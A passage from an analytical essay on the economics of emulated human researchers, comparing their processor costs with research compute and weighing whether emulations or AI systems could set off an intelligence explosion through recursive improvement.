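|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real time, office hours only | 1 | 20,000 | 20,000 | −1.1% |
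| Real time, never rests | 4.4 | 20,000 | 4,600 | −1.0% |
| 2.2× real time, never rests | 9.6 | 20,000 | 2,100 | −0.8% |
| 5× real time, never rests | 22 | 20,000 | 900 | −0.3% |
| Real time, office hours only | 1 | 1 | 1 | +0.04% |
| Real time, never rests | 4.4 | 1 | 0.23 | +0.18% |

An emulation that needs 20,000 processors slows research in every case, even at djbinder's optimistic speed of 5×. One that needs a single processor passes the test by a factor of at least 700. An emulation that engineers had reduced to 2,000 processors would also pass if it ran in real time without rest, since it would use about 460 processors per researcher-equivalent.

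As the laboratory adds minds, experiments become scarce relative to thinkers, so each additional mind adds less. If each mind runs on one processor and never rests, the best split is about 41 percent of the machines for thinkers and 59 percent for experiments. This would give the laboratory 1.8 million researcher-equivalents and make it work about 16 times as fast. If the parallelization penalty, at 0.4 to 0.75, applies to thinking and experiments together, the laboratory would work only 3 to 8 times as fast, but the break-even point would stay the same.

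### What OpenAI's spending implies

The value α = 0.41 comes from OpenAI's budget. Under this formula, a laboratory that spends its money well puts a share α of its research budget into people and the rest into research compute. If it spent less than that on people, it could do more research by moving money from compute to salaries.

TheWrap's *Four Truths About OpenAI’s Wild Financial Position* puts OpenAI's projected salaries for 2024 at $700 million, based on documents the company sent to investors. Epoch AI cites reports of $1 billion for research compute. Salaries' share of the combined total was therefore 0.7 ÷ 1.7, or 0.41.

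Both figures are debatable. The $1 billion was only part of a cost that OpenAI was spreading over several years, and Epoch AI estimates that the company incurred about $2 billion in 2024. Nobody outside the company knows exactly how it separates research from training. In a later analysis, Epoch AI estimates that only about $500 million of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research and development compute went into final training runs, while the rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. Pay is also uncertain, because salaries exclude shares. *AI Leadership Makes for a Difficult Balance Sheet*, an article on OpenAI's finances, reports a guess of $1.5 billion for about 1,500 employees, including shares.

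The table applies the rule to several combinations of these figures, at $2 per processor-hour.

| Pay | Research compute | α | Processors per employee | Most processors worth giving up per researcher-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.7 billion | $1 billion | 0.41 | 38 | 27 |
| $0.7 billion | $2 billion | 0.26 | 76 | 27 |
| $0.7 billion | $4.5 billion | 0.13 | 171 | 27 |
| $1.5 billion | $1 billion | 0.60 | 38 | 57 |
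| $1.5 billion | $4.5 billion | 0.25 | 171 | 57 |

The estimate of research compute changes α a lot but has no effect on the last column. Counting more compute lowers α and raises the number of processors per employee, and the two changes cancel. What remains is

**most processors worth giving up = a researcher's annual pay ÷ a processor's annual rent**

For a laboratory that can hire people and rent machines at market prices, the break-even rule is therefore equivalent to the earlier price comparison. An emulation that needs 2,100 processors per researcher-equivalent costs 37 to 78 times too much. The two tests differ when a laboratory can't rent all the machines it wants. Each processor is then worth more to the laboratory than its rent, so an emulation must use even fewer processors to break even.

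The example's figure of 1,000 processors per researcher was generous for 2024 but is less so now. Epoch AI converts the power capacity of OpenAI's data centres to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. If all of them ran experiments, there would be 850 for each of 2,000 researchers. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. This growth doesn't by itself make emulations more attractive, because a company that triples its spending on processors without tripling its payroll evidently values processors highly, which implies a lower α.

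More recent accounts leave the value of α uncertain. OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025, according to TechSpot. Of that, $10.59 billion went to Microsoft, according to Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. If the Microsoft payments were all for computing and the rest was all staff pay, α would be 0.45. The real figure is probably well below that, because OpenAI also pays other suppliers.

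### When thinking can't replace experiments

The formula so far assumes that thinking can replace missing experiments fairly easily. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If researchers become 1 percent more expensive relative to processors, a laboratory that wants the same output at the lowest cost will use σ percent more processors per researcher. If σ is below 1, the scarcer input limits output, and if σ is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

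The more general formula is

**output = [α × l^ρ + (1−α) × k^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ**

Here l and k are the amounts of thinking and research compute as multiples of what the laboratory started with. When σ is 1, this becomes the earlier formula. The break-even rule becomes

**c/m < [α/(1−α)] × (K/L at the start) × (k/l)^(1/σ)**

For the first emulation, k/l is 1, so σ, which measures how easily thinking can replace experiments, makes no difference. A mind that needs 20,000 processors still adds less to research than experiments run on the same processors would.

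When minds need few processors, σ determines when the laboratory should stop adding them. With its original number of researchers, it should give up at most 695 processors for another researcher-equivalent. With ten times as many researchers and the same research compute, that limit falls to 70 if σ is 1 and to 26 if σ is 0.7. The table gives the best division of a million processors between experiments and minds that each use one processor and never rest, again starting with 1,000 researchers and an α of 0.41.

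| σ | Share of machines for thinkers | Pace of research, before any parallelization penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | unchanged |
| 0.7 | 6% | 2.8× |
| 1 | 41% | 16× |
| 2.58 | nearly all | about 1,000× |

The value of 0.7 comes from a study of labour and machinery in American manufacturing, which may have little relevance to research. The values of 0 and 2.58 are close to the two estimates economists have made for AI laboratories.

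### Opposite answers from the same laboratories

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Each observation covers one company in one year, with its staff, average pay, the price of renting processors, and the computing used to train its models. Processors became much cheaper relative to staff over the period. If the companies responded by raising compute per employee by a larger percentage than the change in relative prices, σ is above 1.

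Measured this way, σ is 2.58, which means that thinking and computing replace each other easily. The standard error is 0.66 once Whitfill and Wu allow for the guesswork in their data.

But the companies' models also grew enormously. If an experiment has to be nearly as large as the best current model to be informative, a laboratory with ten times the processors may be able to run no more useful experiments than before. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a version that counts not processors but experiments near the size of the frontier models. Such experiments became more expensive relative to staff, yet laboratories kept paying for them. In this version, the estimate of σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, a million extra researchers would achieve nothing without more experiments.

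Whitfill and Wu give a reason to doubt the version that counts processors. If it were right, adding the size of a company's training runs to the calculation shouldn't change the answer, but doing so changes the answer completely. The version that counts experiments has a worse problem with its data. Companies don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. As a result, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in their data, and the estimate depends on whether companies employed fewer people for a given amount of training when staff became more expensive relative to processors. They didn't, but companies with eager investors might have hired just as fast even if σ were high. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be "badly wrong".

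Neither version distinguishes faster researchers from more researchers, because no company has employed people who think at five times normal speed. A faster researcher could notice a failing experiment within seconds and stop it, saving computing power that a larger staff might not.

### How fast research could go on a fixed set of computers

Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), which he calls a rough research note, argues that σ is a little below 1. It replies to Epoch AI researchers who had applied the manufacturing estimate to AI research.

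When σ is below 1, research on a fixed set of computers has a maximum speed, however many thinkers join and however fast they think:

**maximum speed-up = (1−α)^(1/ρ)**

Davidson sets α at 0.5. The table adds the lowest and highest values that OpenAI's salaries suggest.

| σ | ρ | Maximum at α = 0.5 | Maximum at α = 0.41 | Maximum at α = 0.13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −1 | 2× | 1.7× | 1.1× |
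| 0.71 | −0.4 | 6× | 3.7× | 1.4× |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 32× | 14× | 2× |
| 0.87 | −0.15 | 102× | 34× | 2.5× |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 1,024× | 196× | 4× |

Davidson finds a maximum below 10 implausible and one below 30 fairly implausible. He argues that a company with trillions of brilliant researchers could improve every part of its software, design much better experiments, and stop each one as soon as it had learned enough. He therefore puts ρ between −0.2 and 0, or σ between about 0.83 and 1. This argument is sensitive to α, since someone who agrees that the maximum must be at least 30 but puts α at 0.13 needs a σ of about 0.96.

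Most of his other arguments are reasons to distrust the manufacturing figure. It comes from factories where the ratio of workers to machines varied by a factor of about two, while digital researchers could change the ratio by a factor of thousands. It also describes the short run. Over decades, companies find new methods that suit whatever they have plenty of, and σ then looks closer to 1. Fast thinkers might find such methods in days or weeks.

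Davidson also points out that laboratories need processors in order to run experiments, and better algorithms let the same processors run more of them. This would help emulated researchers in machine learning even if their own brain models became no cheaper to run. One objection is that only experiments near the frontier count, and those grow as fast as the models do. Davidson answers that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI computing, so the world can run fewer such experiments than ten years ago, yet progress hasn't slowed. A critic noted that the number of experiments may not have fallen inside a single company. One that now spends $100 million on a model could still spend another $50 million on 500 experiments, each a thousandth of the model's size.

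Another critic thought Davidson's own range was too pessimistic and objected to the formula. The critic imagined an AI company with all its present computers but only one researcher, Bob, who thinks at a tenth of normal speed. With a low σ, the formula would imply that adding billions of brilliant colleagues could make Bob's company only a few times faster, but real companies already work far faster than Bob could. The critic added that the computing available for AI experiments had grown by a factor of about 100 million in 13 years, while the number of researchers had grown perhaps a few thousandfold. If computing and researchers were poor substitutes, a shortage of researchers should have stopped progress by now.

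Davidson accepted much of this as an objection to the version that counts processors. He replied that Bob's company would have no use for more computers, while real companies want more researchers and more computers, so neither can yet be the only bottleneck. He thought the version that counts near-frontier experiments holds up better, because their number has changed much less. The history is therefore evidence against a very low σ for computing in general, but the number of large experiments could still limit progress.

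### What AI researchers expected

Five current or former employees of leading AI companies gave estimates in March 2024 for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025). The interviewer asked each to imagine that their company had 30 digital copies of every employee, with the same skills as the originals but thinking 30 times as fast as a human. The company would have 900 times as much thinking, while its computing for experiments would keep growing at the usual rate.

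| Researcher | Speed-up of a past project | Speed-up of AI progress as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5× | 1.5× for the next 3 years' worth of progress, 3× for 30 years' worth |
| 2 | 2× to 10× | about 3× |
| 3 | 8× to 11×, possibly much more | 20× |
| 4 | 10× | 10× for 3 years' worth, about 3× for 10 years' worth |
| 5 | no estimate | 3× for 3 years' worth, 5× to 10× for 10 years' worth |

Most of them said the main constraint was the time that experiments take, and one said that his or her company already had a queue of experiments waiting for processors. They disagreed about how much researchers could learn from each experiment by thinking carefully. One said that running experiments at a smaller scale whenever possible would speed up the experimental work by 5 percent, and another said it would do so tenfold. Some methods fail in small models but work in large ones. For example, training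 with human feedback improved GPT-3 but may not have improved GPT-2.

If 900 times as much thinking makes research 2 to 20 times as fast, a 1 percent increase in thinking speeds research up by 0.10 to 0.44 percent. That is close to the range of 0.13 to 0.41 from OpenAI's salaries. The agreement is loose, because the interview figures already include any parallelization penalty. The sample is also small, and the researchers, whom the interviewer found through professional contacts, probably expect faster progress than most of their colleagues.

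The copies in the interviews came with their own computers, so the interviews leave out the computing needed to run them, which matters most for emulations. Copying 1,500 employees 30 times makes 45,000 minds. If running one in real time takes 9,200 processors, and that number rises in proportion to speed, running all of them at 30 times real time would take about 12 billion processors, nearly 400 times as many as the world had in the autumn of 2026.

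Even at one processor per mind running in real time, the copies would need 1.35 million processors, about four fifths of OpenAI's current fleet. If the whole fleet had been running experiments, then by the earlier formula with α at 0.41, the remaining fifth would support research at only about 40 percent of its former pace. That would reduce the researchers' estimates of 2 to 20 times to between 0.8 and 8 times, so a sensible company would make fewer copies.

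The researchers also expected large gains from faster coding, because in 2024 the time it took to code small experiments often limited how many a team could run. AI systems have since provided much of that gain, so an emulated programmer who arrived later would add less.

### Mathematics, machine learning and laboratory biology

Mathematics depends almost entirely on thinking. With an α of 0.95 and 1,000 processors per mathematician, an institute should give up as many as 19,000 processors for each additional researcher-equivalent. An emulation running on 20,000 processors would meet that threshold if it did slightly more work than one person. But few mathematicians have a use for 1,000 processors, and the institute could instead rent out the 20,000 for about $350 million a year, enough to employ 1,750 mathematicians at $200,000 each.

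Those machines could also run AI systems, which mathematicians are quickly learning to use. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the share of mathematics preprints that acknowledge using AI rose from 4 percent in April 2026 to 25 percent in August, and 6 percent credited AI with a substantial contribution. An emulated mathematician would therefore compete for processors much more with other thinkers than with experiments.

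In machine learning, emulations and experiments compete directly for processors. At OpenAI's pay in 2024, a mind was worth running if it took fewer than 27 to 57 processors for each researcher's worth of work it did. An AI system that occupies 8 to 16 processors all year meets that standard if it does at least 3 to 14 percent as much work per hour as a researcher. An emulation on 20,000 processors would have to do the work of 350 to 750 average employees to meet it.

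An emulation of an exceptional researcher might come close to justifying its processors. Davidson cites a survey by Eli Lifland and Dan Kokotajlo in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster a company would progress if all its researchers were as good as its best one instead of its median one. The median guess was six times as fast. With an α of 0.41, going six times as fast would take 79 times as many median researchers, so the best researcher would be worth 79 median ones. An emulation of that person running at 2.2× real time, without rest, would do the work of about 760 median researchers, just enough to justify 20,000 processors. With an α of 0.6, the best researcher would be worth only 20 median ones, and the emulation would cost nearly twice as much as it was worth. Eight guesses are too few to settle whether the emulation would be worthwhile, but they do suggest that a machine-learning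 company should scan its best researcher if it scans anyone.

In laboratory biology, experiments need cells, animals and equipment more than processors, so an emulation takes little from them directly, but it does compete with them for money. If a technician costs $250,000 a year, including bench and supplies, the $350 million spent on one emulation would pay for 1,400 technicians. Even on djbinder's figures, the emulation would do the thinking of only about 22 biologists.

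Cheap emulations would be worth having, but they would soon run out of results to think about. One researcher in the Forethought interviews made this point about robotics, protein folding and the control of fusion reactors, where physical data would arrive very slowly compared with the thinking available. This researcher thought the best use of that thinking would be to design laboratories that return physical results much faster. If the manufacturing value of σ applied to biology and α were 0.5, unlimited thinking could make research with the existing benches at most about six times as fast. Well before research reached that limit, a biology laboratory would gain more by spending its next dollar on another bench than on more thinking.

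## Whether emulated researchers could set off an intelligence explosion

Some emulated researchers could be engineers who work on making emulations cheaper to run. The same computers would then hold more engineers, who might find the next saving sooner. If each round took less time than the one before, the result would be an intelligence explosion, or accelerating progress in which research produces more or better minds that then do further research of the same kind. Chalmers calls one version, which he traces to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, a "population explosion". In this version, the number of artificial researchers grows rapidly, but they don't have to become more intelligent.

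### When the loop speeds up

Jones's equation for ideas, in which λ is the parallelization penalty and β measures how quickly discoveries get harder, shows when this happens. Let efficiency stand for the number of minds that a fixed set of computers can run. If emulations do all the research, the number of researchers rises in proportion to efficiency, and the equation becomes

**growth rate of efficiency = constant × efficiency^λ × efficiency^(−β) = constant × efficiency^(λ−β)**

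If λ/β is above 1, progress accelerates, and each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last. If λ/β is below 1, each doubling takes longer.

Eth and Davidson (2025) illustrate this in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* with a toy model of AI systems that do AI research. One system writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double efficiency, so the same computers can run two systems. Later doublings take more papers because the easy ideas are gone. The model leaves out any gains in the systems' intelligence, so it describes emulations better than AI. The table extends their two examples to five doublings.

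| Doubling | Minds at work | Papers needed, if the number triples each time | Months | Papers needed, if it rises by half each time | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2nd | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3rd | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 4th | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |
| 5th | 16 | 162 | 10.1 | 10.1 | 0.6 |

In the first example, λ/β is 0.63 and the five doublings take more than two years. In the second, λ/β is 1.7 and they take six months. If the doublings in the second example could continue without limit, efficiency would become infinite after eight months.

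Both examples assume λ is 1. A parallelization penalty (λ below 1) makes the slowdown or acceleration more gradual but doesn't change which one happens. If λ/β is 1.7 and λ is 0.5, each doubling would take 13 percent less time than the last, instead of 25 percent less.

They also assume that no biological researchers are involved. While biological engineers do most of the work, doubling the number of emulations hardly changes the total, so the condition for acceleration becomes

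**emulations' share of the research × λ/β > 1**

Suppose 5,000 human engineers are improving emulation software, and they have one percent of the AI processors that were running worldwide in the autumn of 2026. At 20,000 processors per mind, they could run 16 emulated engineers. Each would do the work of 9.6 people by running at 2.2× real time without rest.

| Efficiency, compared with the start | Emulated engineers | Their share of the research | λ/β needed for acceleration |
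|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 16 | 3% | 34 |
| 8× | 128 | 20% | 5.1 |
| 32× | 512 | 50% | 2.0 |
| 512× | 8,192 | 94% | 1.1 |

At first the loop wouldn't sustain itself, even in a field as productive as chip-making, where λ/β has been about 5. Biological engineers would have to achieve most of the first few doublings. A richer laboratory would start further down the table, but even all the world's AI processors would hold only 1,600 emulated engineers at first.

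### Cheaper emulation software

Engineers might have little left to improve by the time emulations did most of the work. In djbinder's central case, running one mind takes about 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, or 1.2 × 10¹⁸ without the memo's double counting. Reducing that to Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ would require a 600- to 1,200-fold improvement in efficiency, which is nine or ten doublings. Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ would allow three to seventeen doublings.

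Even nine doublings may be too many if the person has to survive them. The tenfold saving that seemed possible earlier amounts to only a little over three doublings.

The table shows how long the later doublings would take if emulations did all the research, λ were 1, and the first doubling took a year.

| λ/β | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time for three doublings | Time for nine doublings |
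|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 4.2 years | 39 years |
| 1 | 1 | 3 years | 9 years |
| 1.4 | 0.82 | 2.5 years | 4.6 years |
| 3 | 0.63 | 2 years | 2.7 years |

If there is room for only three doublings, it hardly matters whether the loop accelerates, because the engineers make emulations eight times cheaper within two to four years and then run out of savings. With nine doublings the difference is large, but every row still ends with the same total saving. A 600-fold saving, if it applied to memory as well as arithmetic, would let the world's AI processors of autumn 2026 run about a million minds. Running in real time without rest, they would do the work of some four million researchers, or nearly half the number now working, which would be an enormous but one-time gain.

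*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls this kind of burst a growth spurt. Its example is the low-level code that runs on AI chips. If that code already reaches half of the chip's peak performance, engineers can at most double its speed, no matter how many of them work on it.

A first emulation that needed more computation would leave more room for improvement. Sandberg's central guess of 10²² FLOP/s is 23 doublings above 10¹⁵, but the world has too few processors to run even one such emulation, so there would be no emulated engineers to start the loop.

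Nobody has measured λ/β for emulation software. Eth and Davidson's estimates for other software include 1.4 for image recognition, 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic problem, and the 0.8 for computer chess. They raise these figures for AI because developers also improve models after training and give them new abilities, each of which might double the number. Their best guess for AI is about 1 to 4. Most of this increase doesn't apply to emulations. Storing numbers less precisely would help, but djbinder has already counted that. Additional training could make the chemist a different person, and giving her new abilities would certainly change her.

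A survey of all kinds of algorithms over several decades found that close to half of the families it covered hardly improved on large problems, while about a quarter doubled in efficiency in less than a year. Software for simulating neurons could belong to either group.

Testing would slow the loop further. Eth and Davidson point out that the time needed to train each new AI model need not stop an explosion if each training run is shorter than the last. If the first run takes two months and each later one takes three quarters as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into eight months. An emulation needs no such training, but a change to its software could slowly damage its learning or judgement. Watching a modified engineer for a subjective year after each of nine doublings would take almost two years at 5× real time, unless the savings also made her faster. Her colleagues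 could run shorter tests, but these might miss the damage, and the laboratory could end up running thousands of copies of an engineer whose mind was failing.

### Better chips, and more of them

Engineers can also make emulations cheaper by improving the computers, which doesn't risk changing anyone's personality. Returns on hardware research have been high. Eth and Davidson cite an earlier estimate by Davidson that the cost of computing has halved about seven times for each doubling of cumulative research spending, or about five times for GPUs between 2006 and 2022. They think these figures may somewhat overstate the returns to research, because experience and larger scale also made factories cheaper to run. Much of the extra spending went on more expensive experiments, which emulated engineers would still have to pay for.

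A speed explosion could happen if processor designers ran on the processors they design. Chalmers explains that processor speed doubles at regular intervals because designers keep working on it, so designers who ran on faster chips would reach each doubling sooner. He quotes a 1996 version by Yudkowsky in which speed doubles every two subjective years of work. The first doubling takes two years, the next one year, the next six months, and speed becomes infinite after four years. Chalmers says the laws of physics would stop this somewhere, but perhaps far above human speed. He also points out that a speed explosion is logically independent of any increase in intelligence, so the idea suits emulations well.

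An intelligence explosion depends on every part of the work getting faster. Suppose the first doubling of chip speed takes two years, with 18 months for design and six for making and testing the chips, and faster thinking shortens only the design. The doublings then take 24 months, 15 months, 10.5 months and so on, but always more than six. Ten doublings take eight years instead of the four they would take if all the work sped up. After that, speed doubles about every six months, which is far faster than chips improve today but is steady growth rather than an explosion.

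Six months is optimistic, since new factories take years to build. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* predicts that physical production will take off only after an intelligence explosion and will grow more slowly. AI would first direct human workers, then run fully automatic robot factories, and finally use very small machines. The amount of physical labour might eventually double in days or weeks. Emulated managers could begin the first stage as soon as they existed, because people already know how to take orders from other people. The later stages need better robots. More thinking would help develop them, but somebody would still have to build and test them.

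### An economy that doubles every month

Hanson expects explosive growth from emulations because an economy whose workers are software can increase its workforce as fast as it can build computers, even when research is slow. His argument doesn't depend on λ/β.

Hanson bases his growth figures on history. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he writes that world output doubled about every 900 years in the farming era and doubles about every 15 years in the industrial era, or 60 times as fast. In a passage that Econlib (2008) reprints, he supposes that another transition follows the same pattern and speeds growth up by a factor of 60 to 250, and says the economy would then double every week to every month. Dividing 15 years by those factors gives about three weeks to three months, which is closer to his later statement, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, that the economy may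 double "every few months or faster".

Two earlier transitions are very little evidence for the size of a third. Econlib (2016) objects that monthly doubling is an extraordinary claim and that Hanson lacks the extraordinary evidence it needs. One reader joked in the comments that output could triple every day if emulations and AIs paid each other for poetry. An economy's measured output can in fact grow a lot without the economy producing more chips or better science.

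The mechanism is more persuasive than the historical pattern. Angle Journal (2015) explains that abundant labour would raise the return on capital. In today's economy an extra machine eventually stands idle because no one is available to operate it, but an emulation economy could copy an operator. The speed of growth depends on how soon a computer earns enough to buy another. For the stock of processors to double every month by reinvesting everything they earn, each one has to earn back its cost in about six weeks. At $2 an hour, a processor would earn $2,100 in that time, which would have to pay for the chip and its share of the building, the power supply and the factories. In 2026, that is a small fraction of the price of the chip alone.

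Emulations wouldn't yet earn even the $2. Even if they ran at 5× real time, their price would have to fall 40-fold before copying ordinary professionals added anything to the economy. Monthly doubling would then require computers that cost much less to build relative to what they earn.

In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated rapid growth on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky thought that a single AI project could improve its own design so quickly that it far surpassed the rest of the world. Hanson replied that progress mostly comes from many small improvements, which people in different firms make and then trade or copy, so even very fast growth would be widely shared. In a 2013 paper, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky framed the question in terms of returns, meaning how much better a mind gets for the thinking it puts into improving itself. He took human evolution as evidence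 that returns need not fall sharply, since natural selection got from an ape's abilities to a person's with a brain only a few times larger.

Hanson's argument is more convincing than Yudkowsky's in the case of emulations. Yudkowsky's case is strongest for an AI that understands its own design and can rewrite it. Emulated engineers would understand the software that runs their neurons, but not how those neurons produce an engineer's mind, so their improvements would mostly be small technical ones that rivals can copy. A superorganism of the kind Shulman described might keep its methods secret for longer, but its lead would still end when it ran out of savings to find.

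### Emulations that design AI

In the remaining route, emulated researchers could build an AI system that does AI research better than they do. The limits on emulation would not apply to that system.

Chalmers doubts that emulation alone would lead to minds above the human level, but he thinks it would probably help people find a method that does. The rest of his argument relies on what he calls a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He accepts that this may be false. If a 10 percent increase in intelligence led to a 5 percent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 percent and so on, the total gain would be only about 21 percent.

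Eth and Davidson's analysis applies fully to AI systems, because an AI, unlike an emulation, doesn't have to remain a particular person, and its developers can use every improvement. Eth and Davidson see no good reason to expect the limit on improvement to lie just above the first AI that can replace human researchers. Training also seems to have room to improve. If a brain does 10¹⁵ operations a second, a person reaches working adulthood after about 10²⁴ operations, while the most powerful models of early 2025 took close to 10²⁶ to train.

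AI would also start with a large workforce. Training a leading model takes so much computing that, by Eth and Davidson's estimate, the same machines can then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. Nobody trains an emulation this way, so the developers of the first one would not already have the machines from training to run copies on.

Their estimate of 1 to 4 for λ/β comes from a period when researchers' computing power grew every year. They lower it to between 0.5 and 2 for a fixed supply of computers, since researchers couldn't run as many large experiments. They put the chance of an explosion driven by software alone at 30 to 60 percent, if people don't prevent it. Progress could be fast even without an explosion. If λ/β is 0.7 and AI software takes a month to become twice as good, it becomes about 30 times better in a little under a year.

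Emulations would have only a temporary part in an intelligence explosion. Suppose that human-level AI is ten years away and that emulations double the pace of the research. AI would then arrive in five years, and the laboratory would do better to run it on the processors the emulations had been using. Hanson's figures also imply that emulated researchers would soon be replaced. He puts human-level AI two to four centuries away, which is 13 to 27 doublings of an economy that doubles every 15 years. If the economy doubled every month and AI research kept pace, the same progress would take 13 to 27 months. An emulated researcher running at 5× real time would experience five to eleven years before an AI could replace her.

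### Whether AI's own loop sustains itself yet

AI research is the one field in which people can now look for such a loop. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, whose lead author is Tom Cunningham of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has the most careful attempt so far. In its main calibration, AI progress sustains its own acceleration if

**return to research × research effort gained per unit of AI ability × AI ability gained per unit of efficiency > 1**

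The first term equals λ/β. Cunningham and his co-authors put it at about 1, because the efficiency of AI algorithms and the effort to improve them have both been roughly tripling each year. They measure ability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests, and estimate the last term at 6.5. One more point therefore has to raise research effort by about 15 percent.

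AI probably doesn't reach the threshold yet. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. It was unclear then whether AI made engineers any faster, but in a more recent survey, Anthropic's engineers said it made them about four times as productive. That is a gain of 9 percent per point, compounded over 16 points. They would have had to become nearly twelve times as productive to reach the threshold, and Cunningham and his co-authors think even a factor of four is very likely too high.

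The 9 percent is an average, though, and the most recent points may be worth more. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. In a comparison by Anthropic, its Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for its 2025 models. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

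Progress can be fast without a self-sustaining loop of improvement. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a "recursive reproduction number", which is like the number of people each patient infects in an epidemic. Above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones in later generations of AI, and below 1 its effects die away. A system can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration. In the paper's simplest model, making researchers more productive from the start speeds up progress but leaves this number unchanged. Likewise, scanning a brilliant engineer instead of an average one would help a laboratory find its savings sooner without making the loop more likely to sustain itself.

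The last two terms of Cunningham's condition are simpler for emulations. Doubling efficiency doubles the number of minds, and the effect on research effort depends on the share of the work that emulations do. Together these give the condition derived earlier. A loop among emulations would also have the advantage that a gain in efficiency would help every field whose researchers had been scanned, because an emulated chemist that is cheaper to run can still do chemistry. Cunningham and his co-authors think that AI, by contrast, may accelerate first at narrow tasks that computers can check, such as making code faster, and only later in the rest of science.

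Emulations would probably arrive too late to set off an intelligence explosion. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives a 60 percent chance that an AI able to build its own successor will exist by the end of 2028, about twenty years before Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation. If AIs building their own successors can cause an explosion, they will probably have done so before emulations arrive. If AI progress has stalled for lack of experiments, chips or factories, emulated researchers will face the same shortages. They could restart it only if AI had stalled because it lacked some ability that human researchers have.
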